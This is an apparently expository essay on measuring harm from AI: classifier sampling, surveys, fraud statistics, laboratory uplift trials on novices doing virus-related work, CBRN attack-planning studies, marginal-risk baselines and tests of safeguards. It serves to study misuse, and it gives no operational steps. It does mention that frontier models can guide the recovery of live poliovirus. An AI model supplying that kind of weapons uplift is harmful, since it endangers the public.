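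For rare harms, a classifier can sort items into suspicious and apparently harmless, and people can then check a sample of each, though the apparently harmless sample is easy to neglect. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts for descriptions of harm from AI, and it selected 575,000. Two researchers checked 50 selected posts and 50 rejected ones. Their accuracy figures imply that about 35 of the 50 selected posts were correctly selected, which would mean roughly 400,000 of the 575,000 were. The figures also imply that the model wrongly rejected one of the other 50.

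One miss in a sample of 50 rejected posts would mean another 100,000 among the roughly five million rejected. Because the sample was so small, the true number of missed posts could be anywhere from a few thousand to more than half a million. A company that estimates misuse from its classifier's flags has the same problem, and should have people check far more than 50 of the items the classifier let through.

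The Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues studied are useful as an early warning of harms that nobody thought to count, but the researchers do not treat them as a measure of how common harm is. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and many of the posts express fears about AI rather than describe harm that has happened.

A social network can measure the spread of fake images better by sampling views than by sampling images. A sample of images gives a fake that a million people saw the same weight as one that nobody opened.

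### Asking victims

Surveys can find victims who never complain to anyone. Mengesha and colleagues consider sexual deepfakes common enough to detect in the general population, and they recommend measuring them with surveys and data from platforms.

A survey researcher might ask 10,000 randomly chosen people whether anyone had made a fake sexual image of them in the past year. If 1 percent said yes, the margin of error from sampling alone would be about 0.2 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that the problem is large, but not to track small changes from year to year. The researcher would need about 40,000 respondents each year to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 percent.

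Wrong answers are a bigger problem for surveys. Many victims don't know that AI-generated images of them exist, so a survey will miss them. Other people may mistakenly answer yes because someone made an insulting but ordinary edit of their photo. If 1 percent of people correctly answered yes and another 0.5 percent did so by mistake, a third of the yes answers would be false. Researchers can reduce these mistakes by asking what the image showed and how the person found out about it. Children are harder to survey, since researchers usually need a parent's consent and a child may not want the parent to know about the image.

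### Fraud and police statistics

Official statistics cover far more victims than a survey can, but only those who report. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024, with losses of $6.57 billion, and about 73,000 in 2025, with losses of $8.65 billion. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI in cybercrime. About 4,400 of that year's investment complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected.

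About 6 percent of these complaints mentioned AI. The share of frauds that used AI is probably higher, because victims may not recognise a synthetic face or voice. There is no comparable figure for 2024, so the 2025 figure cannot show a trend.

Surveys can help correct for unreported fraud. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud, or roughly one in 20, complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. But the surveys are old and cover many kinds of fraud. The average investment complaint in 2025 involved a loss of about $118,000, and someone who loses that much is presumably more likely to report it than someone who loses $50. Multiplying the $8.65 billion by 20 would therefore almost certainly exaggerate the total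 loss.

Small counts can also make trends unreliable. In data collected by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall among large firms to noise and to changes in which organisations supplied data.

Insurance claims could in principle put a price on many of these harms. For now, most insurance against the failures of AI agents is provided by ordinary cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Claims under such policies may not identify AI as the cause. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of incidents, but they warn that AI changes too fast for models based on past losses to keep up.

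### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

For biological weapons there are no victims to count, so researchers measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do, or how much faster they can do it, with an AI system than without one. The most reliable way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which researchers randomly choose some participants to use AI and compare them with the rest.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The trial tested whether chatbots could help novices with the work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates and had no more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from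 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured their capabilities rather than the help available to the public.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

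Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people succeeded in either group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

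Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Their other results favour AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight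 than the main result.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial could overstate the danger because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the right materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they never combined the tasks into one continuous project. It could also understate the danger, because 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better.

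### After newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out where the AI group had failed (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to pick the right fragments from a set of 17 and then assemble them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials were counted as having requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested a lack of practical skill. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the practical stage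 could have been as high as 41 percent, compared with 21 percent for 12 out of 56.

The 29 may have been unusually able, so we can't assume that everyone with good advice would have done as well. But choosing fragments is a computational problem, and the models often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and handled poor prompts much better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift, even if AI had become no better at teaching people to use a pipette.

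Uplift already appears much larger when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which novices worked on biological problems for up to 13 hours, some with models from the same period as those in the laboratory trial. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. They also often did worse than the models alone. The review also reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

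Trials can be too slow to keep up with such changes. In an essay for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial writes that it cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The essay proposes about two trials a year to check whether quicker tests are still accurate. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, since a good classifier can take months to develop. A company therefore has to start building a safeguard based on a prediction, but it can use trial results to decide when to switch the safeguard on.

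Even a precise measure of uplift does not measure harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future trial to only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Uplift trials measure marginal risk on a small scale by comparing what people can do with AI to what they could already do without it. The comparison is needed because a model can give excellent answers and still add little. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which people with limited scientific training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used a search engine, another used an AI model, and a third planned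 without the model on one day and revised its plans with the model's help on the next. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

The model's instructions were sometimes rated equivalent to an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. The comparison between groups is sound, but the test of revised plans is weaker. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so any improvement could have come partly from having a second day to think.

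Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned marginal risk into a procedure for judging models with published weights. It has six steps, shown here for a downloadable voice generator:

1. Specify the threat: criminals clone a relative's voice and ask a parent for money.
2. Estimate the existing risk: how much criminals already take with human impostors or other tools.
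3. Examine existing defences, such as banks that delay unusual payments.
4. Look for evidence of the risk that the new generator adds.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

When Kapoor and Bommasani applied this framework to research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuses, they found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk of open models. They also found that some studies disagreed because they had examined different steps.

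People can follow all six steps and still disagree about the baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief that suggests comparing open models either with closed models or with older technologies. The choice can change how much risk an open model appears to add. A downloadable voice generator adds risk over a closed one mainly because no developer can ban the fraudster, but the risk it adds over a human impostor includes everything that voice cloning makes possible.

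Measuring a generator's harm against a recent baseline favours developers. If each of five successive generators made fraud 10 percent more successful than the one before, each developer could say that its product added little, yet fraud would end up 61 percent more successful than before the first. An old baseline can exaggerate a single developer's contribution. Critics could blame the fifth developer for the whole 61 percent, although without its generator criminals would go back to the fourth and their success would fall by about 9 percent.

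The right baseline depends on the decision. A company choosing safeguards for its own product should compare the product with what criminals could use instead, because that comparison shows how much harm the safeguards can prevent. A government considering a rule for all developers needs the older baseline, since its rule would affect all five generators. The internet baseline is also changing, because search engines now include AI summaries. Hong and colleagues had to block these summaries to keep AI away from their control group, but an ordinary search engine user would not block them.

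### Testing whether a safeguard worked

To learn whether a safeguard reduced harm, a company has to estimate what would have happened without it. The simplest way is to compare the harm rate before and after the change. Mengesha and colleagues interpret OpenAI's figures as showing that the share of bad responses in conversations about suicide fell from 60 to 8 percent within months, as OpenAI replaced and updated ChatGPT's default model. A drop that large and sudden probably resulted from the model changes, though the figures measure responses and not what happened to the users.

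Comparing reported harm before and after a safeguard is added is an unreliable way to measure its effect. Companies tend to add safeguards after a bad month, which is usually followed by a more typical one. If fraud reports average 100 a month and a company reacts when they reach 140, they will probably fall by nearly 30 percent even if the safeguard does nothing. Publicity around the launch can also encourage more victims to come forward, making a useful safeguard look harmful. And if the company releases a better generator at the same time, the comparison can't separate its effect from the safeguard's.

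Introducing a safeguard at different times in different places deals with some of these problems. Suppose a company switches on a filter for cloned voices in one country three months before another. In the first country, fraud falls from 40 to 20 cases per million recordings. In the second, still without the filter, it falls from 50 to 40, or by 20 percent. If the first country would have followed the same trend without the filter, its rate would have fallen to 32. On that assumption, the filter reduced the rate from 32 to 20, or by 37.5 percent. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 50 percent.

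That estimate is reliable only if the two countries are similar enough to follow the same trend. A police campaign in one country or fraudsters moving to the unfiltered service would spoil the comparison. The company can reduce the first problem by using many regions instead of two and choosing their order at random.

The company also needs a measure that does not depend on the safeguard. If it uses the same classifier to block images and to count violations among the images it released, it will find almost none, because the classifier has already removed everything it can recognise. People should check a random sample instead, or the company can use outside complaints and bank records.

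The rarer a harm is, the longer it takes to tell whether a safeguard reduces it. If a type of fraud has ten victims a month in each of two similar groups and a filter halves that number in one group, the counts after one month might be ten and five, a difference that chance could easily produce. After six months, the totals would be about 60 and 30, which would be hard to explain by chance. A company that allowed itself two months to notice a new fraud could therefore need longer than that to learn whether its response had worked.

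Biological attacks are far too rare for such comparisons. The closest substitute is an uplift trial with an extra group that uses the model with its safeguards on. If that group did no better than people with only the internet, while people using the model without safeguards did much better, the safeguards would have removed most of the uplift for users like the participants. The result would not show how a more skilled attacker would fare.
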